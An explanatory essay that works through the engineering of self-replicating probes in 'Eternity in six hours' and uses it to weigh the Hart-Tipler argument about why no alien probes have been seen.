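A front that advances ten light-years at a time needs about 10,000 generations to cross the galaxy, and hardware can drift from its original design or vital parts can run out along the way. A civilisation could avoid most of this by fully industrialising one star system and then launching probes directly at all its targets. A settled system's fan-out is the number of targets it sends probes to. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) consider an extreme fan-out in *Eternity in six hours*, where they calculate that about six hours of the Sun's energy output could launch replicating probes towards every galaxy that a craft at 0.8c can ever reach.

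Their study is the strongest published case that expansion takes relatively few resources. They wrote it to argue that the apparent absence of aliens is more puzzling than previously thought, but the engineering can be judged separately from that argument.

### Two premises

Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering, working out what known physics allows and future engineers could plausibly build. They admit it is much easier to show that a machine is physically possible than to estimate when or how anyone could build it.

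"Eternity in Six Hours" makes two assumptions about future technology. The first is that people will eventually be able to do, under their own control, anything that happens in nature. Since living things copy themselves and think, this implies that people will be able to build self-replicating machines and AI, possibly from programmed cells instead of metal. The second is that machines can take over any task that can be done at all. The size of a project is then a minor obstacle, because machines can build more machines until there are enough for the job.

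These premises do not cover the whole plan. There is no natural example of a 15-tonne object being launched at 0.8c, or of a fusion engine that weighs a few grams, so those parts need their own physical justification.

### A 30-gram replicator and its brakes

Armstrong and Sandberg take 500 tonnes as the upper limit for a replicator's mass, based on Freitas's design. Their lower limit is a proposed molecular assembler of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, which nobody knows how to build. As an example between these limits, they give the acorn, which weighs as little as a gram and grows into a large tree that uses sunlight to make more acorns.

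*The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe* (Armstrong, 2018) puts the replicator's mass at 30 grams, including the AI and manipulator arms. The replicator might crawl over an asteroid like a centipede and extract materials as roots do. Armstrong says many people find the 30-gram figure ridiculous, though it is not clear whether they think it too high or too low.

The probe brakes with a rocket. At these speeds the rocket equation takes its relativistic form:

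launch mass = arriving mass × exp[(c/vₑ) × artanh(v/c)]

Here vₑ is the exhaust velocity, and artanh(v/c) is close to v/c at low speeds but grows without limit as v approaches c. The assumed exhaust velocities are 0.040c for fission, 0.084c for fusion and 0.57c for antimatter. The launch times in the table assume that a swarm of solar collectors converts a third of the Sun's light into electricity, and that launchers convert half of that electricity into kinetic energy.

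| Engine for braking | Cruising speed | Launch mass with 30 g replicator | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5c | 35 t | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 0.8c | 15 t | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
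| None | 0.99c | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes | 754 years |

A probe without an engine relies on the expansion of the universe to slow it gradually relative to the galaxies around it. This works only for the most distant targets.

On arrival, each replicator builds its own swarm and launches probes at the stars of its new galaxy. Two or three generations are enough to reach nearly every star.

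### Taking Mercury apart

The solar collectors form a Dyson swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg would build it from Mercury, which is close to the Sun and rich in iron. Half of Mercury's mass spread over a sphere the size of its orbit would provide 3.9 kg per square metre, the mass of an iron sheet half a millimetre thick.

Dismantling Mercury starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. A tenth of their energy goes to lifting material into space, at about 9 million joules per kilogram, and turning that material into working collectors takes five years. On these figures, the first panels lift about 5 million tonnes of rock in five years, enough for some 670 square kilometres of new collectors. These collectors power much faster lifting, and the cycle repeats. The planet is completely dismantled after 31 years, with most of its material removed in the last four.

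The calculation treats energy as the only limit on growth, but in the final four years the mines and launchers would have to handle roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ kg of rock a second, so they must multiply as fast as the collectors do. Armstrong acknowledges this in the talk: "Completing the loop is the main assumption here."

Waste heat is another problem. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post, calculates that the Sun's full output would heat Mercury's surface to about 97,000 K, far above the melting point of any launch equipment. If half the energy delivered lifts rock and the other half becomes heat, dismantling Mercury takes about 850 years with the surface kept below 2,000 K, roughly where rock and iron melt, and nearly 14,000 years with a limit of 1,000 K. If only a tenth of the energy goes into lifting, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, these times could be nine times as long.

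The 31-year schedule is therefore probably wrong, but the plan does not depend on it. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the collectors to be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, supported by struts. A complete swarm would need iron film weighing about a thousandth as much as Mercury, and Armstrong suggests using a large asteroid instead of the planet. A partial swarm that caught only a ten-thousandth of the Sun's light could still collect the energy for the launch in about seven years, compared with six hours for a complete swarm.

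### Fixed launchers

Armstrong and Sandberg avoid squaring the mass ratio by using rockets only for braking and keeping the launcher in the home system. Their main example is a coilgun, a line of electromagnets that pulls a projectile along without touching it. Existing electromagnetic guns slide the projectile along rails and reach a few kilometres per second.

If the probe feels a constant acceleration a, the launcher's length is

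distance = (γ − 1)c²/a, where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

| Final speed | Length at 1,000 times Earth's gravity | Length at 1 million times Earth's gravity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 9.5 Earth-Sun distances | 1.4 million km |
| 0.8c | 41 Earth-Sun distances | 6.1 million km |
| 0.99c | 370 Earth-Sun distances | 56 million km |

The electronics in guided artillery shells survive accelerations of about 15,000 times Earth's gravity. At that acceleration, a launcher that brought probes to 0.8c would be nearly three times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and operators would have to keep it straight and point it at one galaxy after another. Armstrong and Sandberg give no design for such a launcher.

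The six-hour figure measures energy and is not a realistic launch schedule. Sending 1.52 billion fusion probes in six hours would require 70,000 launches a second. Even at an acceleration of a million times Earth's gravity, each launch would last about 41 seconds, so about three million launchers would have to work at once if each handled one probe at a time. A thousand launchers each firing once a minute would take three years, a negligible delay for a journey of a billion years.

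A laser pushing a sail needs no barrel, but its beam spreads as it travels. In a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, Sandberg suggested keeping the beam narrow with a long line of very thin lenses floating in space. He thought this might be the best launcher, though he and his colleagues had not finished working it out.

### How much depends on the replicator and the exhaust

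Launch mass is proportional to the mass that arrives. A 500-tonne replicator is 17 million times heavier than a 30-gram one, so launches that would take six hours with the lighter replicator would take 11,400 years with the heavier one. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that this is still insignificant on a cosmic scale.

That is true of the energy, but the probes also need fuel. With a 500-tonne replicator, each fission probe would weigh more than 500 million tonnes, nearly all of it uranium. Launching all of them would take about 40,000 times as much uranium as Armstrong and Sandberg estimate Mercury contains. There is therefore too little uranium to achieve the 938 years in the table, however much sunlight the swarm collects.

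The probes would also need a different fusion fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg base their figures on deuterium and tritium, but tritium has a half-life of about 12 years, so none would survive the trip. Helium-3 is an easy substitute because it is stable and yields slightly more energy per kilogram. The builders could get enough helium-3 for the 500-tonne replicator by processing about half a per cent of Jupiter.

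Exhaust velocity matters even more than the replicator's mass because it appears in the exponent. The table shows what a 30-gram replicator needs to stop from 0.8c with different fusion engines.

| Exhaust velocity | Where the figure comes from | Launch mass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.119c | Sandberg's 2018 follow-up | 0.3 t |
| 0.084c | the 2013 study | 14 t |
| 0.042c | half the 2013 figure | 6 million t |
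| 0.033c | the Daedalus design | 9 billion t |

With Daedalus's exhaust velocity, the launch would take about 400,000 years instead of six hours. *Specific Impulse and the Fuel Component of the Probe's Mass* makes the same point about fission, where halving the exhaust velocity makes the fuel about a million times heavier. It credits Oliver Habryka with noticing the problem and suggesting fission-fragment rockets, which he thought might reach exhaust velocities of 0.03c to 0.05c. The fission-fragment design by Werka and colleagues reaches only 0.017c, so a 30-gram replicator stopping from 0.5c would need a launch mass of about 2 billion tonnes.

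### An engine that shrinks to nothing

The braking calculation also requires that only the replicator is left at the end. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the rocket gradually feeds its own engine and tanks into the exhaust. By their figures, a fusion probe is still moving at 0.29c when it has shrunk to one kilogram, and at 0.1c when it has shrunk to 100 grams. An engine weighing less than 70 grams would have to do the rest of the braking, and no known fusion device is nearly that small.

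Fission is worse because it requires a critical mass of fuel. A bare sphere of uranium-235 must have a mass of about 50 kg to sustain a chain reaction, and the fission probe would still be moving at 0.29c when it had shrunk to that mass. Reflectors and other materials can reduce the minimum to around a kilogram, but that is still far too heavy.

The fusion plan would still work if engines had a minimum mass, provided the assumed exhaust velocity is right. If the smallest workable engine weighed a tonne, each probe would weigh about 460,000 tonnes at launch, and the time needed to launch them all would rise from six hours to 21 years.

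Eric Drexler proposed a way to stop the replicator without shrinking the engine. The probe releases the replicator with a small sail, and a laser on the rest of the craft pushes the sail backwards until the replicator stops. The rest of the craft, which holds most of the mass, flies on. Armstrong notes in *Decelerating* that the laser has to slow only the payload, not unburnt fuel.

Drexler's method avoids the need for an impossibly small engine and, in theory, saves an enormous amount of fuel. Stopping 30 grams from 0.8c with a perfect mirror takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁵ joules of light, the energy in 8 kg of fusion fuel. A laser that was 10% efficient would need 80 kg of fuel, compared with 14 tonnes for the rocket. But the beam has to stay on the sail while the sail slows down. If the beam kept its focus for 10 million kilometres, as Starshot's kilometre-wide array would, the probe would have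 to carry a laser of more than 10 terawatts, over a hundred times Starshot's power.

### Dust and the needle-shaped probe

Armstrong and Sandberg give their probe no shield. They assume it can repair the damage from any impact below 800,000 joules, about the energy of a grenade, and that anything stronger destroys it. They then use the exponential survival formula to work out how many probes to send.

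For the longest trips at 0.99c, the formula gives about 31 probes per galaxy, which the paper rounds up to 40. The paper's text gives the distance as 4.09 megaparsecs, but the calculation needs gigaparsecs (1 gigaparsec is 3.26 billion light-years), the unit used in its table of distances. At 4.09 megaparsecs, a single probe would almost certainly arrive.

The result also requires a frontal area of only one square centimetre. Fifteen tonnes of frozen deuterium behind a front that small would form a rod about 750 km long, and tilting it by a few thousandths of an arcsecond would double the area exposed to dust. Sandberg acknowledged in the interview that a javelin-shaped probe eventually becomes long enough to be hit from the side.

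A thicker rod requires many more probes. At 0.8c, the same dust model gives about 24 probes per galaxy for a front of 10 square centimetres, and tens of trillions for 100 square centimetres. Even with the larger front, the rod would be 7.5 km long. Fast fusion probes therefore need shields. Sandberg said that an unpublished, informal analysis found that builders who could place individual atoms could make good enough shields.

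Dust is up to a few million times denser inside a galaxy than between galaxies. Sandberg estimated that an unshielded probe at 0.99c could travel about 1,194 megaparsecs between galaxies before it was likely to hit a dangerous grain, but only about a thousand parsecs, or 3,300 light-years, inside one. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that this may make it impossible to launch directly from the Sun. They suggest launching from a few staging points several thousand parsecs outside the galaxy. Reaching those points and building another swarm there would require at least one ordinary round of interstellar replication before the six-hour launch could begin.

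Their warning about intergalactic dust, by contrast, seems too pessimistic. They write that ten times as much large dust would make it difficult to leave the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes ours. Sandberg's later figure implies that probes could still travel about 119 megaparsecs through ten times the dust, and the Local Group is only about 3 megaparsecs across.

### Better routes

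Armstrong and Sandberg note that aiming probes at clusters or superclusters and spreading out from there could use 100 to 1,000 times less energy than sending probes to every galaxy separately. Armstrong mentions this as an option if the probes turn out to be heavy.

Sandberg (2018) finds in *Space races* that stops can also extend a probe's reach. At 0.5c, a probe that coasts all the way can reach 1.24 gigaparsecs before the expansion of the universe carries the remaining galaxies out of range. If it stops every billion years to refuel and regain its speed, it can reach 2.31 gigaparsecs. At 0.8c, stopping extends the reach by about 60%.

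Settling nearby stars first can speed up a long journey. In Sandberg's example, one group uses 80% of a solar system's resources to travel 200 light-years at 0.83c and arrives after 240 years. A poorer group could manage only 0.55c, but if it first gathers resources from neighbouring stars, it can launch faster probes and arrive after 214 years. It loses this advantage if it spends more than 40 years gathering. Sandberg cautions that the strategy could fail because putting new resources to use takes time, which he estimates at about 40 years. With that delay, the poorer group would probably arrive later on a 200 light-year journey, but a delay of decades would hardly matter over millions of light-years.

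### Direct launches within one galaxy

Spreading through the Milky Way alone requires much less demanding technology. Suppose a civilisation sends a 500-tonne replicator to each of the galaxy's 250 billion stars at 0.1c, and each brakes using an engine with Daedalus's exhaust velocity. If the engine and tanks weigh little, each probe has a launch mass of about 10,500 tonnes. With the efficiencies Armstrong and Sandberg assume, a complete swarm could power all the launches in seven months. If each probe weighed as much as Freitas's 10.7-million-tonne ship, the launches would take about 600 years.

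Energy would therefore not be the main limit for a civilisation with a Dyson swarm, even if its replicators were heavy and its engines no better than Daedalus's. None of the objections above refutes this part of the argument.

The probe's endurance is a harder limit. Flights across the galaxy at 0.1c take up to a million years, and the flights to other galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg consider take millions or billions. They argue that if a probe's contents can be made inert enough for an interstellar trip, they could probably be made inert enough for an intergalactic one. But radiation damage would keep building up throughout the flight, even if the probe is kept cold.

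A moderate fan-out would be a good compromise. With hops of 1,000 light-years, each flight at 0.1c takes 10,000 years, and crossing the galaxy takes about 100 generations instead of 10,000. If each system launches 1,000 probes and only 1% of them succeed, the reproduction number is still 10. That leaves a large margin for accidents and gradual decline, but not for a fault that stops the replicator at every star.

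Armstrong and Sandberg assume a replicator instead of designing one. An acorn grows into an oak using soil, air and water, but their replicator has to start on a bare asteroid and build mines, computers, launchers and eventually a Dyson swarm. It could easily carry the plans, but today's AI servers are thousands of times too heavy for it, so it might have to build its own computer before it could run an AI capable of directing the work.

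In the interview, Sandberg gave the distribution of large dust grains the highest of three priorities for further research, and better designs for self-replicating factories the lowest. The reverse order seems more sensible. More dust would require more probes or shielding, but without a working replicator there would be no swarm to launch the probes and no way to build anything at the destination.

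## What the absence of visible probes shows

Self-replicating probes would need somewhere between a few million and two billion years to cross the galaxy. The galaxy is over 13 billion years old, yet nobody has found a probe in the solar system. Michael Hart argued in 1975 that if other civilisations had settled the galaxy, they would have reached Earth by now. In 1980 Tipler replaced Hart's settlers with machines, which need no life support. The Hart-Tipler argument can be set out in four premises:

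1. Self-replicating probes can work.
2. If the galaxy had produced other technological civilisations, at least one would have launched such probes long ago.
3. The probes would have reached the solar system by now, and people would have noticed them.
4. Nobody has noticed any.

Therefore the galaxy has produced no other technological civilisations.

The conclusion follows only if every premise is true. If no factory can make its own computer chips from rock, for example, the galaxy could contain thousands of civilisations but no self-replicating probes, and the solar system would look just as it does now. We therefore cannot tell from the absence of probes alone whether the galaxy has no one to build them or such probes do not work.

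Lack of time probably doesn't explain the absence of visible probes. *The Search for Technosignatures* cites an estimate that 75% of the stars in the galaxy's habitable zone are older than the Sun, so other civilisations could have had a long head start.

The claim that people would have noticed probes is less secure. Ornstein (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, summarised Tipler as saying that the galaxy would be so full of probes that we could not have missed them. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), Tipler wrote that "they aren't here", but explained this as meaning that aliens are "not obviously present" on Earth or in the solar system, which leaves open the possibility of a probe that is present but not obvious.

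### Would every civilisation hold back?

Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983. One of their objections was that settlement might spread too slowly to have reached us yet, but their reasons for the delay apply to living settlers, not machines.

They also expected the danger of runaway replication to deter prudent civilisations. In Ellery's account of their argument, unchecked probes would number about 10⁴⁷ after 150 generations, or roughly a million years, and would then start to consume one another. Growth would have to stop sooner, because the galaxy's stars and gas would provide only a milligram or two for each probe. But even a far smaller population would be alarming, and some civilisations might well refuse to take the risk.

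Refusal explains the absence of visible probes only if every civilisation refuses. If each independently has a 99% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refuse is 90% for ten civilisations but only 0.004% for a thousand. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) credits David Brin with making this point in 1983. Kipping cites a later term, the "monocultural fallacy", for the mistake of expecting all civilisations to behave alike.

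All thousand might still refuse if they shared a reason that any intelligent being would discover. Nobody has identified such a reason, and at least one research group on Earth, Ellery's, is already trying to develop self-replicating machines.

Sagan and Newman also suggested that some civilisations might build machines to hunt down replicators, so that a single civilisation could restrain all the others. However, the hunters would have to patrol everywhere replicators might go, including the solar system, and nobody has found any here either. They also proposed that probes deliberately avoided the solar system because intelligence was evolving here. But a probe that arrived a billion years ago would have found nothing on Earth that looked likely to become intelligent soon.

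Tipler's 1982 reply to his critics, also titled *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, sorts their objections into technical ones and ones about the sociology of aliens. Technical obstacles better explain a universal absence because they affect every civilization. Drake (1985) discussed the possibility that space contains occasional particles about a centimetre across, which would hit a probe travelling at 0.05c with the energy of about 40 tonnes of TNT. He noted that studies of meteors do not support this idea, at least for the inner solar system. Probes would also be absent if no civilization could build ones that make furnace linings and chips, or ones that survive centuries of ageing.

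Ellery argued in 2022 that no technical obstacle is likely to stop every civilization from building self-replicating probes, because humans are already developing self-replication and have no reason to think they are unusual. The argument is much less convincing because no machine has yet copied itself from raw rock.

### Filling the universe

In June 2026 Kipping extended the argument from the galaxy to the universe, using a deliberately simple model with three parameters. They are the rate at which galaxies launch self-spreading probes, the speed of the probes, and the earliest date at which any galaxy could launch them. A galaxy becomes permanently "infected", in Kipping's term, when it launches probes or when probes from elsewhere reach it. If X is the average number of launches that could have infected a given galaxy by now, the infected share of all galaxies is

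f = 1 − e^(−X)

Half the universe is infected when X reaches 0.69, which takes about one launch per million galaxies if probes travel at 0.1c and launches are possible from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. So few launches are enough because the probes from each one spread to many other galaxies. On Kipping's assumptions, probes launched at the earliest date would have reached about three million galaxies by now.

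The starting date allows evolution as much time as it took on Earth. Kipping also tried a more cautious date of 7.3 billion years, which leaves time for rocky planets to form first, and the requirement rose to one launch per 240,000 galaxies. With the earlier date and probes travelling close to the speed of light, it fell to one launch per billion galaxies.

The volume that probes reach is proportional to the cube of their speed, so at 0.01c they reach about a thousandth as many galaxies as at 0.1c. The table uses the earlier starting date.

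| Galaxies that have launched probes | Infected share at 0.1c | Infected share at 0.01c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 7% | 0.007% |
| 1 in a million | 50% | 0.07% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | almost 100% | 50% |

A tenfold increase in launches takes the universe from half full to almost completely full, so the universe would be partly filled today only if the launch rate fell within a narrow range.

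The model assumes that the probes never stall. At the density of galaxies Kipping uses, neighbouring galaxies are typically about 15 million light-years apart, so a flight between them at 0.1c would take around 150 million years. No spacecraft has yet worked for even a century. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that launching such probes would take little energy, but the probes would still have to survive the flight. The model limits the number of successful launches, and civilisations could be far more common than such launches if few or none of them can build probes that last.

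### What our own existence can tell us

Kipping also assumes that infected regions stop producing observers like us, perhaps because the probes use up the planets. Every such observer would then live in an uninfected region, whether probes had filled 1% of the universe or 99.9%. We therefore could not infer how much of the universe is infected from living in an uninfected region ourselves.

For example, suppose life arises equally often in two universes, but nobody launches probes in the first, while probes have filled half the galaxies in the second. If the filled galaxies still had observers who noticed the probes, only half of the second universe's observers would see none. Seeing no probes would then favour the first universe by two to one. If the filled galaxies have no observers, every observer in both universes sees no probes, so seeing none favours neither universe.

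That last step treats us as randomly chosen from the observers that exist, which philosophers call the self-sampling assumption. A rival rule, the self-indication assumption, also gives more weight to a universe with more observers. The second universe has half as many observers as the first, so under this rule the odds return to two to one in favour of the first.

Kipping adds that a universe in which civilisations arise more often probably has more launches too. If λ is the launch rate and k is a constant that depends on the probes' speed and starting date, then

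number of observers ∝ λe^(−kλ)

A higher λ means more civilisations but leaves fewer places for them to arise. The number of observers is greatest when kλ = 1, at which point 63% of galaxies are infected. The self-indication assumption therefore suggests that probes have filled a large part of the universe, while the self-sampling assumption gives no such reason to expect this. Philosophers have not agreed on which assumption is right, so neither result deserves much weight.

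Other galaxies provide evidence that largely avoids this problem, because astronomers could look at a filled galaxy from outside. Ivliev cites a survey of infrared data from the WISE satellite that looked for galaxies where a civilisation had turned much of the starlight into waste heat, and found no obvious cases. This result counts against probes that build Dyson swarms around most stars, but not against probes that use little energy.

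### Weighing the explanations

Bayes' theorem shows how far an observation should change someone's mind. After the observation, the probability of each hypothesis is proportional to

prior probability × probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true

We may see no probes because civilisations are common but self-replicating probes do not work, or because civilisations are so rare that none has arisen near enough to reach us. Under either hypothesis, we would almost certainly see no probes, so seeing none leaves the odds between them unchanged. Someone who initially thought unworkable probes were three times as likely as rare civilisations should still think so.

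The absence of visible probes does count against a further possibility, that civilisations are common and their probes work. Suppose that, if this were true, there would be only a 10% chance that people would have seen no probes so far. The table shows how three people with different priors should update their beliefs.

| Starting view | Civilisations common, probes fail | Civilisations very rare | Civilisations common, probes work |
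|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts that probes work | 60% → 82% | 10% → 14% | 30% → 4% |
| Doubts that civilisations are common | 5% → 9% | 45% → 82% | 50% → 9% |
| Undecided | 20% → 43% | 20% → 43% | 60% → 13% |

The absence of visible probes is a sound reason to doubt either that civilisations are common or that probes work. Only the first doubt leads close to Tipler's conclusion that extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist.

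The priors are very uncertain. Ivliev cites Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who argue that, given how little is known about the origin of life and intelligence, we could plausibly be alone in the observable universe. Other evidence could help separate the hypotheses. A factory that copied itself on an asteroid would count heavily against the idea that probes cannot work, and finding that life began independently elsewhere near the Sun would make it less likely that civilisations are rare because life is rare.

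The example's 10% chance of having seen nothing is also a guess. If it were 90%, the undecided person would still give a 57% probability to common civilisations with working probes, only slightly below the original 60%. The strength of the Hart-Tipler argument therefore depends on how likely people were to have found a probe by now if probes existed.

### Where people have looked

*The Search for Technosignatures* calls the argument flawed because people have barely begun a systematic search. It lists the resolution of existing maps as half a metre for the Moon, 250 metres for Mercury and about 10 km for the moons of Uranus. Freitas would put his factory on a moon of a giant planet, where it would dig a pit 40 km across. On a map of a Uranian moon, that pit would be only about four times as wide as the smallest visible feature, and a dead probe ten metres long would not show up.

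Experts disagree even about the Moon. Ellery writes that maps of the Earth and Moon are good enough to exclude artefacts on the surface. *The Search for Technosignatures*, which lists Ellery among its authors, says that a systematic search of the lunar images remains to be done. The second view seems right, because an artefact could go unnoticed in images that no one has searched. At half-metre resolution, the Moon's surface fills about 150 trillion pixels, far too many to check by eye. In early tests, software picked out the Apollo 15 lander as an anomaly, but no one has yet run such programs over the whole Moon.

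A surface search also covers only recent history. Ellery estimates that small impacts would destroy or bury a lunar installation within 40 to 80 million years on average, and within 300 million for the toughest materials. That is 1 to 7% of the Moon's age. Probes that stayed and kept repairing their equipment should still be visible, but any installations abandoned a billion years ago would have been destroyed or buried.

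Astronomers have also checked objects passing through the solar system from other stars. *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (Davenport, Sheikh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the three known at the time and found no credible evidence that any of them was artificial. Astronomers had searched all three for signals with radio telescopes. The most disputed was 'Oumuamua, which accelerated slightly as it left the solar system in a way that gravity could not explain. Some astronomers suggested that sunlight was pushing a thin artificial sail. Later work showed that the object's brightness did not vary as a sail's would, and that escaping gas or sunlight acting on a natural object could explain the acceleration.

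Three natural objects provide little evidence about replicating probes, which would stop in the solar system instead of flying through. A radio telescope would detect no signal from a probe that had run out of power. The new Rubin Observatory in Chile should make such checks routine. Davenport and colleagues cite a forecast that it will observe between 6 and 51 interstellar objects in ten years. They recommend watching for sudden changes of course, because an object arriving at 60 km/s, as the third one did, would have to brake very hard to stay.

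### What a probe would leave behind

Nuclear waste might outlast any building. Ellery expects a lunar factory to run on thorium, which its reactors would convert to uranium-233 and then split. The waste would include neodymium-144 and barium-137, so an unusual ratio of thorium to either could reveal an ancient reactor. Scientists similarly used a shortage of uranium-235 to recognise that a natural uranium deposit in Gabon had run as a reactor 1.8 billion years ago.

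Ellery's full lunar industry of 1.5 million factories would burn nearly 4,000 tonnes of thorium a year, while the Moon's crust holds about 10¹³ tonnes. After a million years, the factories would have used only 0.04% of it. That change would be hard to detect in average lunar rock, though a waste dump would stand out if someone happened to sample it.

Ellery is less hopeful about finding traces on asteroids. A replicator would recycle most of its waste, and the rest would look natural. Treating minerals with acid produces clays much like those already in asteroids, and marks left by digging would be hard to tell from collision damage. Fuelling a fusion starship would remove only about a trillionth of the helium-3 in Jupiter's upper atmosphere, far too little to measure.

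Ellery also suggests that probes might have buried a gift on the Moon, such as a machine able to build other machines, to compensate later inhabitants for the materials the probes used. This is much more speculative, because it depends on what aliens consider fair trade. It is also nearly impossible to disprove, since a search that finds nothing may not have dug deep enough.

A dormant probe would leave even less evidence, because it would send no signals and would be about as warm as the rocks around it. *The Search for Technosignatures* gives an engineering rule of thumb that a device wears ten times faster in use than when dormant, so a probe meant to watch a planet for a very long time would probably be switched off for most of that time. The asteroid belt would be a good place to leave one, because objects there can keep stable orbits for billions of years.

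These gaps matter more for some kinds of probe than for others. People would have noticed if replicators had consumed the asteroid belt or surrounded the Sun with collectors, so the absence of unrestrained replicators is well established. But nobody can yet rule out a single inactive machine the size of a car.

### Quiet expansion

Ivliev argued in 2026 that successful expansion would be sparse and hard to see. A civilisation with self-maintaining industry in space would want backups of its knowledge and biology around other stars, and could send them on small machines that use little power, stay dormant for long periods and copy themselves only under strict limits. Ivliev does not claim that such quiet probes surround us. Ivliev prefers to explain their absence by supposing that no old civilisation close enough to send them here reached this stage, because this explanation does not require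 civilisations to agree to hide or hold back.

In Ivliev's example, a 10 kg probe travels at 0.01c, which takes 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. That is a modest amount, but it doesn't include the energy needed for braking. If each successful probe makes two or three more, the probes occupy between a million and a billion sites within a few million years. However, it is far from clear that 10 kg is enough to start a factory, since Borgue and Hein's 70 kg design still needs 23 kg of parts from Earth for every copy.

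Ivliev treats the lack of artefacts here as informative even if expansion is quiet, but the numbers in the example give this little support. A billion sites among the galaxy's 100 billion stars would be one star in a hundred. If the probes chose stars at random, there would be at least a 99% chance that none had come here, so finding none would hardly count against expansion on this scale. The absence would mean more if probes favoured systems with living planets, as Ivliev expects them to.

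Ivliev recommends searching the Moon, the asteroids and stable orbits for small, inactive objects, and says that finding nothing in sensitive searches would strengthen the case that such civilisations are rare. Finding nothing would equally support the explanation that their probes do not work.
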